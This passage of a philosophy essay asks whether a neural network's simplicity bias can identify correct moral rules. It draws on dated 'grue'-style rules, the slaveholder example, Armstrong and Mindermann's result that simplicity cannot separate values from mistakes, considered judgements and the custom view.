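Kagan's discussion of the slaveholder suggests another way to reject the dated rule. He objects to "dangling distinctions", distinctions that people treat as morally relevant although no more general distinction explains why. Skin colour is one, and the year 2030 seems to be another. But someone whose basic moral words have the date built in will make the same complaint about our rule. Zhao notes that most people accept some dangling distinctions even after reflection, such as the one between doing harm and allowing it.

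Others deny that simplicity is a virtue in moral theories. *Moral Theory*, the first chapter of a planned book, recognizes only modesty, coherence, unifying power and predictive power as virtues. A short theory could have all four, but its shortness would not count further in its favor.

The probability argument also assumes that there are moral facts for a theory to match. Zhao thinks philosophers who regard moral facts as part of the natural world can expect them to be simple, because nature often is, but those who regard morality as a separate domain have no such reason. Zhao finds no good alternative argument that philosophers who deny moral facts could use. Convenience doesn't justify preferring simple theories, because people judge most everyday cases without effort, while a simple theory like utilitarianism requires them to work out the consequences of many possible acts.

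### Separating values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why a learner that observes people can't rely on simplicity to separate their values from their mistakes. If it could, it could correct their verdicts by discounting the mistakes, which would help to connect accurate prediction with correctness.

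They model a person using two functions. The reward function R assigns each action in each situation a number representing how much the person values it. The planner *p* turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's reasoning and biases. The behaviour π is what the person does in every situation. A pair (*p*, R) is compatible with the behaviour if *p*(R) = π.

Take a man who tells his friends the truth but lies to his boss. His friends say that he values honesty and that fear gets the better of him. Other pairs fit his behaviour exactly as well:

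| Pair | What he values | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| (*p*, R) | honesty | well with friends, badly when afraid |
| (−*p*, −R) | dishonesty | badly with friends, well when afraid |
| (*p*_π, 0) | nothing | does the same things whatever he values |
| (*p*_g, R_π) | whatever he actually does | perfectly |
| (−*p*_g, −R_π) | the opposite of what he does | always takes the worst option by his own values |

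The second row has a counterpart for every person. If we define the reversed planner by (−*p*)(R) = *p*(−R), then (−*p*)(−R) = *p*(R) = π, because the two reversals cancel.

Simplicity doesn't remove the strange pairs in the last three rows. The proof has three steps:

1. A short program can recover the behaviour from any compatible pair, by applying the planner to the reward function. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
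2. Short programs can also build the strange pairs from the behaviour. R_π, for instance, gives 1 to whatever the man does and 0 to everything else.
3. The strange pairs are therefore almost as simple as any compatible pair can be.

The friends' explanation probably needs more information, because it has to specify how much each bias distorts each choice. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the friends' explanation is more complex. If it needed 100 more bits, a prior that falls as 2^(−K) would make the strange pairs about 10^30 times as probable as the friends' explanation.

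The result about reversed values doesn't rule out a large difference in probability. A short program converts (*p*, R) into (−*p*, −R) and back, so their complexities differ by at most a small constant. But if the reversal takes 20 bits, one pair may still be about a million times as probable as the other. Which pair is more probable depends on the description language, so simplicity still gives no independent reason to prefer honesty. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their results hold only for "reasonable" languages, because someone could invent a language in which the ordinary explanation is a single symbol. They also found that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

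For moral rules learned from behaviour, the most important assumption is that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, the learner can't tell which verdicts express the person's values and which are mistakes. The slaveholder's verdicts could come from a value he holds or from a prejudice that distorts his belief in equal treatment, and simplicity gives no reason to choose the second explanation. Knowing his values would not show that they are right either. Armstrong and Mindermann treat their result as an instance of Hume's point that nobody can derive an ought from an is without further assumptions.

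Evidence from inside a person can help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, a poker player who stays in the game against Bob. One program makes her stay because her cards will probably win. Another makes her stay because Bob's confidence suggests that she will lose, and she wants to please him by letting him win. We could tell whether she wants to win or to please Bob by reading her program, provided we already know what its variables stand for.

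People judge one another's values and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation.

### Whether a match with morality would be a coincidence

Another objection applies to any argument from the simplicity bias to moral correctness. The bias comes from the map between weights and functions, the network's components and the coding of the data. None of these depends on what is right or wrong, so it would be a coincidence if the simple rules were also the correct ones. For example, a random network's last-layer weights are distributed symmetrically around zero, so it is as likely to label cruelty right as wrong.

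(Many philosophers think that moral truths could not have been different, which makes "whatever was right or wrong" hard to interpret. The objection can do without the phrase, because it needs only the claim that no moral fact helps to explain the bias.)

The objection as stated would also count against using the bias in science, since networks would have had the same bias even if every emerald first examined after the changeover were blue. In science, though, researchers can find out when a prediction fails, and engineers can then change the network, so the bias doesn't need to match the world by luck from the start.

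This may be one reason to doubt that a preference for simplicity carries over from science to ethics. Huemer has argued that the scientific reasons for preferring simple theories don't apply in philosophy, while Bradley (2018), in *Philosophers Should Prefer Simpler Theories*, argues that they do. Even if Bradley is right, we would still need some way to discover that a simple moral rule is mistaken.

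### Considered judgements as a test

The usual reply is that we can test moral theories against considered judgements, the verdicts people give when they are calm, well informed and have nothing to gain. Suppose a simple theory implies that it is right to push one person to his death to save five others. The vast majority of people think this would be wrong, and a defender of considered judgements counts that against the theory, much as a failed prediction counts against a theory in physics. Zhao also treats judgements like observations that may be mistaken.

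Ethics even seems to have an advantage here. Before the changeover, nobody can look at an emerald that will first be examined after it, but people can ask now whether an act of cruelty in 2031 would be wrong. Almost everyone says it would, so the dated rule already seems to fail. Particularists and their opponents typically agree that people sometimes know what would be right in a hypothetical situation.

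But the verdict that cruelty in 2031 would be wrong may itself be a projection. A mineralogist is equally sure that an emerald first examined in 2031 will be green, and nobody counts her confidence as an observation of that emerald. A person who grew up with the date-dependent moral words would be just as confident that cruelty in 2031 would be permitted. The emerald's colour will help cause what people see, but philosophers dispute whether the wrongness of an act can cause a judgement in the same way.

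The reply works better if moral truth depends on human attitudes, a view that Zhao counts as a form of realism. Considered judgements would then help to make moral claims true, so they would be good evidence, and it would be no coincidence that they matched the truth. But on this view a network's simplicity bias has authority only where it predicts those judgements, and a complicated rule that predicted them better would have more authority.

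The slaveholder is a problem for either version. He may be calm and well informed and still accept his rule, and if all his neighbours agree with him, their considered judgements will confirm it. A useful test would have to include objections from people outside the group, especially those whom the rule harms. It could also require him to reconcile the rule with his other commitments, for instance by explaining why skin colour matters when he would reject an equally unexplained distinction that put him at a disadvantage.

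### Habits that survive criticism

On the custom view, a moral generalization can be privileged only by passing tests like these. The dated rule about cruelty is not privileged, because nobody has projected it and its words are not entrenched. The slaveholder's rule was entrenched in his society, but it has not survived criticism. "Cruelty is wrong" has a long history of use, and people have kept it after many challenges.

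Simplicity can still play a part in choosing a moral generalization. *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice* (2013) discusses explication, in which philosophers try to say what made past uses of a concept correct and how its use should continue. They often compare such proposals by their simplicity and their fit with past use. A network's simplicity bias could produce similar proposals, since it favors some of the many rules that fit past verdicts. People would then criticize these proposals and keep the ones that hold up.

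The normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe are a natural candidate for such a custom, but calling them a custom does not justify them. A society could have always used the dated words, like Goodman's grue speakers, and have criticized its rules as carefully as we have. It might still follow a different rule about cruelty from ours after 2030. A defender of the custom view accepts this and denies that either society's rule could have any authority beyond custom.
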